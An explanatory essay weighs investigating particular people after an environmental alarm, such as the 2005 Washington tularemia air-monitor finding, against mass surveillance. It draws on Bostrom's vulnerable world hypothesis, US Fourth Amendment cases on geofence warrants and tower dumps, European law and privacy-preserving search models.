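# Investigating particular people after an environmental alarm, as an alternative to mass surveillance

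## The two-step design and the problem it is meant to solve

Some dangers leave traces in the air, in sewage or in network traffic, and instruments can detect those traces without monitoring anyone. An environmental alarm is a signal from a sensor or log that something dangerous is present in a place or computer system, but it doesn't indicate who caused it. Targeted investigation means searching, questioning or monitoring particular people because evidence points to them. Mass surveillance means collecting or examining information about a whole population without evidence against its members. In the two-step design, investigators wait for an alarm before investigating particular people, in the hope of catching attackers without watching everyone else. Whether it can work depends on its speed, especially against AI-enabled threats (attacks that people carry out with the help of AI, or harmful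 action by an AI system on its own), and on whether investigators limit themselves to people the evidence points to.

Washington, D.C., had such an alarm in September 2005. Air monitors around the National Mall detected low levels of *Francisella tularensis*, the bacterium that causes tularemia, or "rabbit fever", according to a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advisory, *Presence of low levels of Francisella tularensis in the Washington D.C. area* (2005). The monitors, part of the federal BioWatch program, had sampled the air from 10 a.m. on a Saturday to 10 a.m. on Sunday. Tens of thousands of people were on the Mall that Saturday for antiwar demonstrations and the National Book Festival, CIDRAP News reported in *Tularemia agent found in DC air, but no cases seen* (2005). Experts consider the bacterium one of the six agents terrorists are most likely to use as a weapon. It also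 infects wild animals and ticks, and Department of Homeland Security officials thought it had probably got into the air naturally.

The Los Angeles Times' *The biodefender that cries wolf* (2012) reports that officials considered closing the Mall. It counts the episode as a false alarm, in the sense that there was no attack, though the bacterium may well have been present. The CDC asked doctors to report patients with matching symptoms. It did not recommend preventive antibiotics, because the usual incubation period of three to five days had passed with no rise in illness, later air samples were clean, and the disease is treatable and does not spread from person to person. Local health officials learned of the result only on September 30, after that period had ended. According to Boston University's *Government's Response to Tularemia Concerns Some*, a Homeland Security official maintained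 that the finding had never counted as "BioWatch positive."

If they had judged it an attack, the FBI would have led the law enforcement response, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The BioWatch Program*. Its agents would have started with a day's worth of air samples and no suspect. Anyone upwind of the monitors in those twenty-four hours might have released the bacterium, or someone might have left a device behind and gone home before the crowds came. The obvious first step would have been to list everyone present, and a large share of the people on that list would have been there to protest against a war.

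### How the design works

A government in that position has three policies open to it. It can sense only the environment and answer every alarm with treatment, warnings and containment, which means stopping the harm itself (closing a site, isolating a machine, blocking an account) without first knowing who caused it. That spares everyone's privacy and leaves the attacker free to try again. It can watch everyone all the time, so that when a filter tests positive a recording of the culprit already exists. Or it can take the middle course and investigate people only after an alarm, which involves six steps:

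1. An alarm comes in from a sensor or log that does not identify anyone.
2. Technicians confirm it, by repeating a laboratory test or ruling out a fault. The figure that matters is the alarm's predictive value, the share of alarms that are real. In 2005 a Washington laboratory tested the filters and the CDC in Atlanta then ran further tests.
3. Investigators work out the candidate set: all the people the alarm could point to before anyone has ruled any of them out. They may use a reverse search, which starts from a place, time or search term and asks a database who matches. A geofence warrant, for example, asks a company which phones were in a given area at a given time. If they already have one person, they can treat that person as a seed and move outward by hops, each hop leading from someone to the people in contact with them. Health departments do something similar in contact tracing,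 when they find and warn or isolate the people whom an infected person may have infected.
4. A court or other authority applies a legal threshold. The usual demand is for particularized suspicion, meaning specific facts that point to this person and not merely to a group, a place or a type of person. US law has a lower level, reasonable suspicion, for a brief stop, and a higher one, probable cause, for a search warrant. It also tolerates some suspicionless searches, such as checkpoints, of people against whom there is no individual evidence.
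5. Investigators search, question or monitor whoever meets the threshold. Their aim is attribution, that is, establishing who is responsible.
6. They close the file on everyone they have cleared and delete the data. If they skip this, every alarm leaves behind a database of innocent people, and enough alarms add up to mass surveillance by installments.

The hard part is getting from the candidate set to facts that meet the legal threshold for looking closely at one person. Investigators may have to look at data about thousands of people to find those facts.

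### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best-known case for mass surveillance. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

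The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is. States cannot monitor and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose. They also lack a reliable way to solve global coordination problems. Human motives vary so widely that some people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

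Policing matters most for the type of vulnerability Bostrom calls "easy nukes". Other types in his typology don't all call for it, since some arise between states and others from millions of small harmful acts, as with carbon emissions. Suppose that a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery were enough to make a nuclear bomb. Keeping the method secret would fail because others would rediscover it, and restricting the materials would fail because they are everywhere. Punishment would not deter people who accept being caught. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is undeterrable in this way. At one in a million, a world of eight billion has eight thousand such people, and if police stopped ninety-nine in a hundred of them, eighty cities would still be destroyed. He concludes that states would have to be able to intercept anybody who *begins preparing* such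 an act, since an arrest afterwards would come too late.

His illustration is the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software classifies what the wearer is doing, and suspicious scenes go to a human officer, who may ask questions or send the police. He calculates that covering the whole world would cost about $140 per person a year, which is under 1 percent of world output. This design also follows an alarm with a closer look, but its alarm depends on recording every person continuously, whereas an air filter can raise one without recording anyone.

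Bostrom's recommendation is conditional, though readers often take it as unconditional. If the hypothesis is true, the need for protection is a reason to build such a capacity, and the more probable the hypothesis, the stronger the reason. Bostrom grants that the same capacity could entrench despots and make people guarded and conventional, and he "offers no judgment about the overall balance". He also considers a milder version, in which states build the system in advance and keep it on standby, because a new danger might leave only hours or days to react, which is too little time to build it. But he quotes a warning against even compulsory home cameras "activated only by warrant", since whoever inherits the cameras may not respect the warrant. His partial answer is to require several independent parties to consent before anyone can use the system.

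He acknowledges that fear could lower the threshold for detaining people. He expects that after a few cities were ruined, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, a ratio that no court applying probable cause could accept.

### Three questions that decide feasibility

Bostrom writes that whether interception can work depends on how long it takes to put the technology to destructive use, how observable the necessary actions are, and whether an observer can distinguish them from behavior that nobody wants to prohibit. He raises these points briefly, about total surveillance, but they are more serious for the two-step design because its investigators start with less information.

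Detection, confirmation, narrowing the candidate set and getting legal authority must all happen between the first trace of preparation that a sensor can register and the attack itself. There was no such interval on the Mall, because an air filter registers a release, and the release is the attack. That kind of alarm can at most allow early treatment and, with luck, an arrest before the next attempt. To prevent a first attack, the sensor has to pick up signs of preparation, such as residues in a building's wastewater or unusual traffic on a network. Someone who works at home with ordinary materials may leave no such trace.

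Harmless causes can also set off the alarm. Tularemia bacteria occur in nature, and a culture of a dangerous microbe may belong to a vaccine laboratory. Each such cause lowers the alarm's predictive value and adds more innocent people to the candidate set.

Investigating afterwards is good enough for some threats. Bostrom gives the example of dangerous emissions, which take years to build up, so a state can hold polluters to account after the fact and tolerate a few who escape. At the other extreme is a single release of a pathogen that could kill billions, where missing one attacker is fatal. Most of the interesting cases for a two-step design lie somewhere between, with attackers who need several tries, accomplices, or months of work. Bostrom's more modest proposals would also help here. For example, he suggests leaving DNA synthesis to a small number of closely monitored providers instead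 of selling everyone a machine. An alarm about a synthetic pathogen would then lead investigators to a few customer lists instead of a whole city.

### Replies to Bostrom

His premises are open to doubt. To cause a catastrophe, the same person or group must have the motive, the knowledge and the means. People who want mass destruction for its own sake are few, and probably not well connected or especially competent. Groups that use terror to get something can sometimes be bargained with. Terrible attacks that look feasible on paper have mostly not happened, which suggests they are harder than they look, the would-be attackers are inept, or existing policing is more effective than people think. It might also be possible to slow the development of the most dangerous technologies.

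These doubts do not refute the hypothesis, which Bostrom leaves open, because an undiscovered technology could be far easier to use than anything known now. But they do matter for the choice of policy. If the dangerous people are few and clumsy, their preparations will tend to take a long time and leave detectable signs, which gives an alarm followed by an investigation its best chance of working. Surveillance of everyone has to be close to perfect and close to global to provide the promised protection, and its drawbacks begin well before that.

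In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant part of the apocalyptic residual, so expanded surveillance and policing, however well-intentioned, could produce more of the people they are meant to stop. His main illustration is a character in a Chinese science fiction novel, so the claim is little more than a hypothesis worth testing. If it is right, it favors watching fewer people, provided those few are not chosen unjustly.

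Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, takes the danger seriously but strongly dislikes the Panopticon. He asks whether anyone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", a system that detects and suppresses catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties, including privacy, at least as good as those people have today. He uses "provably" somewhat loosely, to mean mathematical proof where the subject allows it and very strong practical safeguards elsewhere. He is hopeful because existing surveillance systems developed with little outside oversight and seldom split the work among parties with different motives, so obvious improvements remain untried. He leaves the question of how to build such a system to later work.

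The two-step design is one candidate for what Nielsen asks for, but neither he nor Bostrom nor Ćirković worked it out. It combines a threshold from the law of searches, contact tracing from public health, and computer science methods for searching a network while exposing few of its members.

### Whether targeted surveillance is milder

In *The Relative Moral Risks of Untargeted and Targeted Surveillance*, the philosopher Katerina Hadjimatheou argues that investigating a few people is often no gentler than watching everybody. Her spectrum runs from untargeted surveillance, which covers everyone in a place or engaged in an activity, like airport screening or speed cameras, to measures that act on specific information linking a particular individual to a particular incident. Random checks, fishing expeditions and profiling fall in between.

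Her argument is based on stigma, which she understands as marking a person out as having an undesirable characteristic, in this case a failure to keep the community's rules. People are stigmatized when they are singled out. Walking through a metal detector carries no stigma because everyone has to do it, but a passenger whom guards pull from the line is humiliated in front of the others. The stigma is worse when the suspected offense is more serious, when more people see, and when the search implies more guilt, as a house search does compared with a bag search. By that measure, being suspected of releasing a biological weapon must be among the most stigmatizing things that could happen to an innocent person.

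More targeted surveillance is better at finding wrongdoers, but it intrudes more deeply on fewer people and stigmatizes them more. Less targeted surveillance is better at deterring wrongdoing and burdens each person less, but it affects many more people, most of them plainly innocent. The risk of discrimination is highest at intermediate levels of targeting, with profiling, where officers have the most room to generalize about types of people. British counterterrorism law once let police stop and search people on little more than a hunch. Hadjimatheou cites figures showing that 0.6 percent of those searches in 2008–09 led to an arrest, and the burden appears to have fallen disproportionately on Asian and Muslim people.

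Her favorable examples of untargeted surveillance involve enforcing the rules of one bounded activity, such as flying or driving. She writes that untargeted surveillance would have to be as pervasive as in Orwell's *1984* to deter crime in general, and she thinks targeted methods usually suit the criminal law better. Stigma is also only one of the harms in question. People who are constantly recorded may grow timid even though nobody has been singled out.

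Her closest parallel to the two-step design is street CCTV. The cameras record everyone, but officers watch only the footage that independent information connects with an incident, and nearly all of the moral harm falls on the people they then scrutinize. An air filter improves on the first stage because it records no one, but it also leaves investigators with no footage to consult. They will want records from phone companies, shops or camera owners, so a design that avoids mass surveillance at the sensor may come to depend on mass collection by private firms.

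The candidate set falls awkwardly in the middle of Hadjimatheou's spectrum. By her reasoning, checking everyone in it equally, as a metal detector does, avoids stigma only where the check enforces a rule of the activity itself. Checking all drivers for speeding stigmatizes none of them, but singling out drivers of a certain kind of car because it suggests tax evasion does. Releasing bacteria has nothing to do with protesting or buying books, so questioning the whole Mall crowd of September 2005 as possible suspects would have stigmatized the demonstrators, even if agents had treated everyone equally. Approaching the same people as possible patients, as the CDC's request to doctors did, implies much less suspicion, as long as the health records stay out of the criminal file.

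## What the law requires before an alarm can lead to a person

If agents had judged that the tularemia finding of September 2005 came from an attack, the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution would have governed most of what they did next. It forbids unreasonable searches and seizures and allows a warrant only on probable cause. The warrant must describe the place to search and the people or things to seize. The amendment restrains the government, so it mostly does not apply to private companies that search their own systems.

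Judges first decide whether what officials did was a search, because officials need no evidence against anyone to do something that isn't a search. If it was a search, judges ask whether it was reasonable, which in a criminal investigation usually means that officers needed a valid warrant. In a two-step design, the alarm usually won't be a search, but the investigation that follows usually will be, so the legal difficulty arises at the second step.

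### Whether the alarm itself is a search

Officials conduct a search when they physically intrude on someone's property to learn something, or when they invade an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Placing an air filter beside a public path is not a search under either test, but placing one close to a home may be.

In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana under heat lamps at his home in Oregon. They scanned the building with a thermal imager for a few minutes from a car across the street and saw that the garage roof and one wall were unusually warm. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that this was a search, because the agents had used a device not in general public use to learn something about the inside of a home that they could otherwise have learned only by going in. It made no difference that the image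 was crude. Justice Scalia noted that the same device might have shown when someone took a nightly sauna. Justice Stevens, dissenting, thought officials should be free to detect whatever leaves a building and enters the public domain, including odorless gases, airborne particulates and radioactive emissions, any of which might be a hazard to the community.

Four years later, in *Illinois v. Caballes*, the Court allowed the use of a drug-sniffing dog. A state trooper had stopped Roy Caballes for speeding, and while the trooper wrote a warning, a colleague walked the dog around the car. The dog alerted at the trunk, where the officers found marijuana. The Court held that the sniff needed no suspicion because it could reveal only contraband, which nobody has a right to possess. It distinguished *Kyllo* because a thermal imager also picks up lawful activity.

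A sensor's legal position therefore depends partly on what else it could reveal. One that reacts only to a nerve agent resembles the dog. A sewage sampler that sequences all the genetic material in the water is closer to the thermal imager, because the same sample could also reveal illnesses. Even a narrow pathogen sensor does not detect only contraband, since tularemia bacteria occur in nature and some laboratories lawfully hold dangerous cultures. Justice Souter objected in *Caballes* that the infallible dog was a legal fiction, citing tests in which dogs alerted falsely between 12.5 and 60 percent of the time. But he expressly reserved judgment on detecting explosives or chemical and biological weapons carried by a terrorist whom nobody suspects.

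Where a city takes the sample also matters. In *California v. Greenwood* (1988), the Court held that police don't need a warrant to search garbage left at the curb. By analogy, a city probably doesn't need one to sample sewage at a treatment plant, where the waste of thousands of households has mixed. The analogy gets weaker as the city samples closer to individual homes. A sample from a single house's outlet would show what the residents had been doing indoors, and they can hardly avoid using their drains.

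### Suspicion of a place and suspicion of a person

The modern rule about suspicion comes from *Terry v. Ohio* (1968). A Cleveland detective, Martin McFadden, watched two men take turns walking past a store window and peering in, about a dozen times in all, and then confer with a third man. McFadden thought they were planning a robbery, so he stopped them, patted them down and found guns on two of them. The Supreme Court upheld the stop because what McFadden had seen gave him specific grounds for suspicion. Under the ruling, an officer may detain someone briefly on less than probable cause, and may pat the person down for weapons if there is reason to think the person is armed, but must be able to justify these actions with specific facts rather than a hunch.

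In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), police had a valid warrant to search a tavern in Aurora, Illinois, and its bartender for heroin. They also patted down about a dozen customers and found heroin on one of them, Ventura Ybarra. The Court ruled the search of Ybarra unconstitutional. The officers knew only that he was in the tavern, and "mere propinquity" to people suspected of a crime does not amount to probable cause. They also had no reason to think he was armed, so *Terry* did not justify the pat-down.

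An environmental alarm gives investigators less to go on than the police had in that tavern, where they at least suspected the bartender. The alarm may be excellent evidence that something dangerous was in a place, yet almost no evidence about any one person there. If one person in a crowd of 40,000 released the bacteria, presence alone gives each of them a one in 40,000 chance of being the attacker, and less if the attacker may have already left. Courts refuse to put a number on probable cause, but a chance that small is clearly not the "fair probability" it requires.

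Suspicion of any one person is easier to justify when only a few people could be responsible. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), police found cocaine in a car with three men in it, none of whom would say whose it was. The Court unanimously upheld the arrest of one of them, reasoning that people who share a small car are often engaged in something together. By the same reasoning, an alarm inside a locked laboratory with three keyholders could justify much more than an alarm in the open air. The placement of sensors therefore partly determines whether a judge will later sign a warrant.

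Suspicion of a place can also justify searching it, even if its owner is innocent. *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978) allowed police to search a student newspaper's offices for photographs of demonstrators who had injured officers, although nobody suspected the paper of anything. If sewage samples led to a particular building, a judge could issue a warrant to search it before police had a suspect, though *Ybarra* would still protect people who happened to be inside.

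Reverse searches resemble both precedents. A judge can treat a phone company's database as a place that probably holds evidence, like the newspaper's offices, or as a room full of customers, each of whom the police must have a reason to search. Much of the disagreement among judges is about which comparison to accept.

### *Chatrie v. United States*

The U.S. Supreme Court considered the reverse search in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on June 29, 2026. On May 20, 2019, a man with a gun had robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Witnesses and camera footage showed that he had come from the corner of a church next door, apparently talking on a phone. The police could find out nothing more. On June 14, they applied for a geofence warrant directed to Google, whose Location History service logged the position of a user's phone about every two minutes, to within roughly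 20 meters. The warrant followed a three-stage procedure that Google had worked out with law enforcement as such requests multiplied.

| Stage | What Google gave the police | Phones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Locations, without names, of phones within 150 meters of the credit union from 4:20 to 5:20 p.m. | 19 |
| 2 | Movements inside and outside that circle from 3:50 to 5:50 p.m., still without names | 9 |
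| 3 | Names and contact details | 3 |

One of the three was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area right after it. The trial judge thought the warrant plainly unconstitutional but admitted the evidence because the police had relied on it in good faith. On appeal, the judges of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, split seven to seven on whether there had been a search, and the chief judge took no side.

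The U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that there had been a search. Justice Kagan's opinion, which four others joined, built on *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). In *Carpenter*, police investigating robberies had obtained seven days of a known suspect's cell-tower records. The Court called this a search because people carry their phones into homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters. Location History was more precise than those records. The government argued that two hours of it revealed too little to count. Kagan replied that two hours can show who went to a clinic or a political rally, and that the amendment applies however small the intrusion. She borrowed *Kyllo*'s comparison with an officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only the rug. The government also argued that Chatrie had given the data to Google voluntarily, as a bank customer gives deposit slips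 to a bank. Kagan answered that storing data with technology companies is part of using a smartphone.

Kagan did not accept an argument that defenders of the two-step design can make, that the intrusion is smaller because nobody looks at the records until there has been an alarm, and then only at the relevant hours. She reasoned that once everyone's movements are in a database, any place that later becomes interesting, such as the route of a protest march, has in effect been under surveillance all along. Choosing the right two hours with hindsight is more a convenience for the police than a limit on their power. She did not forbid such searches, but they ordinarily need a valid warrant, and a footnote preserves the usual exception for emergencies.

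The Court left it to the Fourth Circuit to decide whether this warrant was valid, which requires probable cause and a sufficiently particular description of the search at each stage. Chatrie's lawyers called the first stage a general warrant, an open-ended authority to rummage that the Fourth Amendment was meant to abolish. The government answered that the police had good reason to believe Google held information that would help solve the crime, which is essentially the argument from *Zurcher*.

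Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have held that at least the second and third stages violated the amendment. The warrant said officers would "attempt to narrow down" the list, but it set no criteria for doing so and did not require them to return to the magistrate. They first asked for further data and account details on all nineteen phones, and cut the list only because Google insisted. They settled on nine phones, and the data for three of those showed trips to or from places such as homes, a school and a hospital. The police decided for themselves whom to look at more closely, and Google's policy was the only check on them.

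Investigators following up an alarm can address this criticism by returning to a judge before each stage to explain why these nine phones, or these three, deserve a closer look. The Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes a county detective in Minnesota who did part of this by obtaining a further warrant before learning any names. Further warrants don't help with the first stage, when investigators know nothing about anyone and ask for everybody's data.

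Justice Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search, but because he considered Location History Chatrie's own property, like an electronic diary that Google kept for him. Justice Alito dissented, arguing that Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the data because it covered a short time, centered on a public place and came from an optional service that most Google users did not use. Justice Barrett agreed that Chatrie had no such expectation. Alito, joined on this point by Justice Thomas, also objected that the Court was giving an advisory opinion, since the evidence would be admissible under the good-faith rule whatever the Court decided. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) says Alito is probably right that Chatrie will gain nothing.

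The good-faith rule also matters for catastrophic threats. Prosecutors usually can't use what an unlawful search turned up, but under this rule they can if officers reasonably relied on a warrant. The risk of losing evidence matters much less to an official who mainly wants to prevent a second release than to a detective building a case.

*Chatrie* may also have come too late to affect the database it concerned. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020, but in July 2025 it moved Location History onto users' own devices and says it can no longer answer such warrants. Other apps still collect locations, and the UNC School of Government gives Starbucks as an example. After an alarm, investigators would have to approach several companies, each with a partial list of the devices in the area.

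The warrant's validity was still undecided in the autumn. On October 20, Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026) reported that the Fourth Circuit would hear the case again. A former magistrate judge and a group of law professors have urged the court to find the warrant too broad, according to Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants*. In *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, the law professor Orin Kerr (2026) had argued to the Supreme Court that a geofence warrant sufficiently limited in time and space is not a general warrant, and that the first stage of this one was limited enough. Although he wrote in support of the government, he thought it unclear whether the second stage was constitutional.

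### Tower dumps and keyword searches

With Google's database gone, the obvious substitute is a tower dump, in which a phone company hands over records of every phone that connected to a cell tower during a given period. On August 5, 2026, five weeks after *Chatrie*, a federal judge in Mississippi, Carlton Reeves, held that no warrant can authorize one. Arnold & Porter's *Signal Lost* (2026) describes the case. A magistrate judge refused the first application from federal agents investigating gang crimes that spanned fourteen months. The agents then submitted a much narrower one, for 10 to 30 minutes of records at each of six locations within a two-day span, and asked only for phones that had connected to at least two of the towers. The magistrate refused again, and Reeves agreed.

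An investigator with alarms at two or three sites would want to use this technique, since few innocent people would have been at all of them. Reeves acknowledged that it is "uniquely effective" when the same people are responsible for several crimes. But he objected that the companies would have to search all their records to find the overlap, and that narrowing the results afterwards cannot cure an unparticularized search. He relied on *United States v. Smith* (2024), in which the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled geofence warrants unconstitutional. On his reading of *Smith*, the government needs probable cause for each phone number in the dump, which no environmental alarm could provide.

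The ruling binds no other court, and there is no clear route for an appeal. Arnold & Porter note that the Eighth Circuit, in the Midwest, accepted a tower dump in 2021 on the kind of evidence that Reeves found inadequate. Other federal courts have disagreed about whether a tower dump is a search. The Congressional Research Service cites a Michigan court that found no privacy interest in five hours of tower data because that was so much less than the seven days in *Carpenter*. That reasoning looks weak after *Chatrie*, although the Supreme Court did not address tower dumps.

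Police use keyword warrants to find out from a search company who looked up a particular term. Denver police investigating an arson that killed five people asked Google who had searched for the address of the house. Colorado's highest court held in *People v. Seymour* (2023) that this required a warrant, but Pennsylvania's held in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025) that a keyword search did not. The law firm Paul, Weiss expects litigants to test this split after *Chatrie*, and the defense lawyers' association NACDL already argues that such demands now need a valid warrant.

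A keyword search after a biological alarm might find someone who was still preparing an attack, but it is also the reverse search most likely to sweep in people because of their interests. Few people look up the address of an ordinary house, but students, journalists and worried parents all search for the names of pathogens, especially once an alarm is in the news. Limiting the search to the weeks before the alarm would exclude some of these people. Criminal Legal News' *Beyond Geofence Warrants* groups keyword warrants with searches of the prompts people type into AI chatbots, and describes their shared method as "searching first and developing suspicion second."

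### Filtered dragnets

The law professor Jane Bambauer defends some of these methods in *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment*. A filtered dragnet is an automated search that compares everyone's data with the details of a crime and gives the police no information until it finds someone who is very probably the offender. In DNA matching, a familiar example, a computer compares the profile from a crime scene with every profile in a database, and the detective learns only about the match.

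On this view, having a machine process everyone's data first is less alarming than it looks, because no official learns anything about a person until there is enough evidence to justify it. Conventional detective work also exposes many innocent people, when officers question neighbors, stop people on weak evidence or search the wrong house. Officers' prejudices affect who those people are, whereas a filter applies the same test to everyone. Bambauer worries more that a government able to detect every offense easily could enforce petty or oppressive laws against whomever it chose. That is a reason to limit filtered dragnets to serious crimes, which by any definition would include a biological attack.

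*Caballes* gives the idea some support, since under it a method that can reveal only wrongdoing is not a search. But a location filter that picks out the wrong person reveals something lawful and possibly private about them, such as their presence near a credit union. *Chatrie* also repeats an old rule that whether something is a search "does not depend on what it finds", which makes it hard to excuse a search on the ground that most people's data produced no match.

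The Virginia warrant was a weak filter by Bambauer's standard. Police saw the movements of nine people, most of whom had nothing to do with the robbery, and ended up with three names. If the robber was certain to be one of the three and nothing distinguished them, each had a one-in-three chance of being guilty. A stricter warrant would have had Google search for phones that arrived from the direction of the church shortly before 4:50 and left immediately after the robbery, and give police a name only if exactly one phone matched.

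That works because the police knew so much about the robbery. Investigators on the Mall would have had nothing so specific. Tens of thousands of phones would match, so a filter with a properly set threshold would return nobody. Lowering the threshold until the filter returned names would make it an ordinary dragnet again. The threshold must also allow for the chance that the attacker left the phone at home, in which case even a unique match would belong to an innocent person. A filtered dragnet therefore suits an alarm with a precise time and place, or several alarms with a common pattern, but is of little use after a single vague alarm.

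The objection that this is still a search of everyone depends on when the search happens. Gorsuch wrote that the government searched Chatrie's data as soon as it compelled Google to go through it at the first stage. If that is right, the government presumably also searched every other account Google had to check. About 592 million people had Location History turned on in 2018, according to a Google estimate reported by the Congressional Research Service. Under Kagan's opinion, the search happens when police gain access to the data. That is easier to reconcile with Bambauer's argument, because police never gain access to the accounts that don't match. The clearest judicial answer so far is Reeves's rejection of the two-tower application, which was a ruling against the filter.

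A person loses very little when a computer compares their record and discards it. But the comparison requires a database of everyone's movements. Someone also has to keep the threshold where the court set it, because officers may ask for more than they need, as they did in Virginia at the first opportunity.

### Searches that need no suspicion

A government could try to avoid these requirements by relying on exceptions. The Supreme Court allows some searches without suspicion, such as drug tests of railway workers after accidents, when officials have a "special need" beyond ordinary law enforcement. Judges then weigh the public interest against the intrusion.

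*Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000) shows how much the purpose of a stop matters. Police had stopped 1,161 vehicles at roadblocks, walked a drug dog around them and made 104 arrests, a hit rate of about 9 percent. The Court ruled the program unconstitutional because its primary purpose was to find evidence of ordinary crime. Yet ten years earlier it had upheld a Michigan sobriety checkpoint where police arrested fewer than 2 percent of the drivers, because its immediate aim was to get drunk drivers off the road.

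Justice O'Connor's opinion in *Edmond* adds that the Fourth Amendment would "almost certainly" permit an appropriately tailored roadblock to thwart an imminent terrorist attack. The remark was not necessary to the decision, so it is not binding, but few judges would want to rule against such a roadblock during an attack. Justice Robert Jackson made a similar point in 1949, when he wrote that stopping and searching every car leaving a neighborhood might be reasonable to save a kidnapped child, but not to recover a few bottles of bourbon.

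*Illinois v. Lidster* (2004) is probably more useful in practice. A hit-and-run driver had killed a cyclist in Lombard, Illinois. A week later, at the same place and time of night, police stopped every car for a few seconds, asked whether the occupants had seen anything and gave them a flyer. They caught Robert Lidster driving drunk. The Court upheld the stops because police were asking the public for help with a crime that someone else had probably committed. Agents could have questioned the Mall crowd on the same basis if they had treated people as possible witnesses and kept the questions brief. This would also have reduced the stigma that Hadjimatheou describes.

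Lower courts have given police somewhat more leeway to prevent terrorism. After the London bombings of July 2005, New York police began inspecting the bags of randomly chosen subway passengers, who could refuse and leave. In *MacWade v. Kelly* (2006), a federal appeals court upheld the program as serving a special need, even though the police could not cite a specific threat.

Public health is another possible basis, but officials cannot relabel a criminal investigation as a public health measure. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), a state hospital tested pregnant patients for cocaine and passed positive results to the police. The Supreme Court held that testing them without their consent was unconstitutional because its immediate purpose was to gather evidence for law enforcement, even if the ultimate goal was to get women into treatment. A health department that swabbed everyone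 near an alarm and sent the results to the FBI would face the same objection.

The law on fires is neater. Under *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978), firefighters need no warrant to enter a burning building, and investigators may stay for a reasonable time afterwards to find the cause. To come back later, they need an administrative warrant, which they can get without suspecting anyone. Once they have probable cause to believe it was arson and want evidence for a prosecution, they need an ordinary criminal warrant. Much the same sequence would suit a pathogen alarm in a laboratory or an apartment building, because it lets officials deal with the danger immediately but requires them to justify a search to a judge when they begin looking for a culprit.

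A catastrophic alarm would bypass only part of the two-step design. If a sensor in a station detected an attack and there was reason to expect another within hours, police could almost certainly close roads, check bags and question everyone leaving. *Chatrie*'s footnote also leaves room for an emergency request for phone locations. But these cases concern short, limited intrusions on many people. None of them would let agents search the homes of everyone on the resulting list, which would still require particularized suspicion.

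An alarm that takes days to confirm, as the 2005 alarm did, also fits poorly under an exception for imminent attacks. If police acted before confirmation, they would be using emergency powers over large crowds mostly because of harmless bacteria or faulty equipment. The exception is easiest to defend when a sensor has a high predictive value and gives fast results, but that combination is hard to achieve.

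### The European test

European human rights law has no direct counterpart to the American rule about suspicion of each person. Under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, an interference with private life must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim and be necessary in a democratic society, which includes being proportionate to the aim. A very grave threat can therefore justify a very broad measure if the safeguards are good enough. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted in principle that states may intercept communications in bulk. It still found Britain in violation, partly because a minister rather than an independent body authorized the interception, and because analysts could use search terms linked to particular individuals without prior internal approval. The second point resembles Justice Jackson's complaint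 about the later stages in *Chatrie*.

In 2006, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a practice more like building a candidate set. After September 11, 2001, police had collected records from universities, registration offices and other bodies and searched them for terrorist "sleepers" using criteria such as age, sex, student status and Muslim faith. In North Rhine-Westphalia alone, they gathered data on about five million people. The search uncovered no sleepers. The court held that police may run such a search preventively only when facts indicate a concrete danger to something as important as human life or the security of the state, and that the general threat since the attacks was not enough.

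A confirmed environmental alarm could supply such facts. German police might then lawfully compile a list that the judge in Mississippi would refuse to authorize, though they would still have to show that the danger was continuing and that no less intrusive measure would be enough.

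## Mathematical models of searching for a few people without exposing the rest

Judges decide case by case whether a search is targeted enough, and they have reached very different conclusions about tower dumps on similar facts. Two groups of computer scientists have tried to define the question in a way that lets them prove an answer. Michael Kearns, Aaron Roth and two colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania designed a way to search a social network for a hidden group so that the resulting arrests reveal very little about innocent people's contacts. Aaron Segal, Joan Feigenbaum and Bryan Ford used encryption to let investigators search phone records without being able to read most of them. Both groups were responding to the National Security Agency's practice of following chains of phone calls outward from a suspect, and to the number of people those chains reach.

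### How a candidate set grows with each hop

If each person has called or texted 30 others during the period under investigation, one hop from a suspect reaches 30 people, two hops reach 900, and three hops reach 27,000 (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016, *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance*). Web Policy's *MetaPhone* (2013) gives the general formula, in which a search out to *h* hops covers (*d*^(*h*+1) − 1)/(*d* − 1) people if everyone has *d* contacts. In this example the total is 27,931, counting the suspect and the people reached at every hop.

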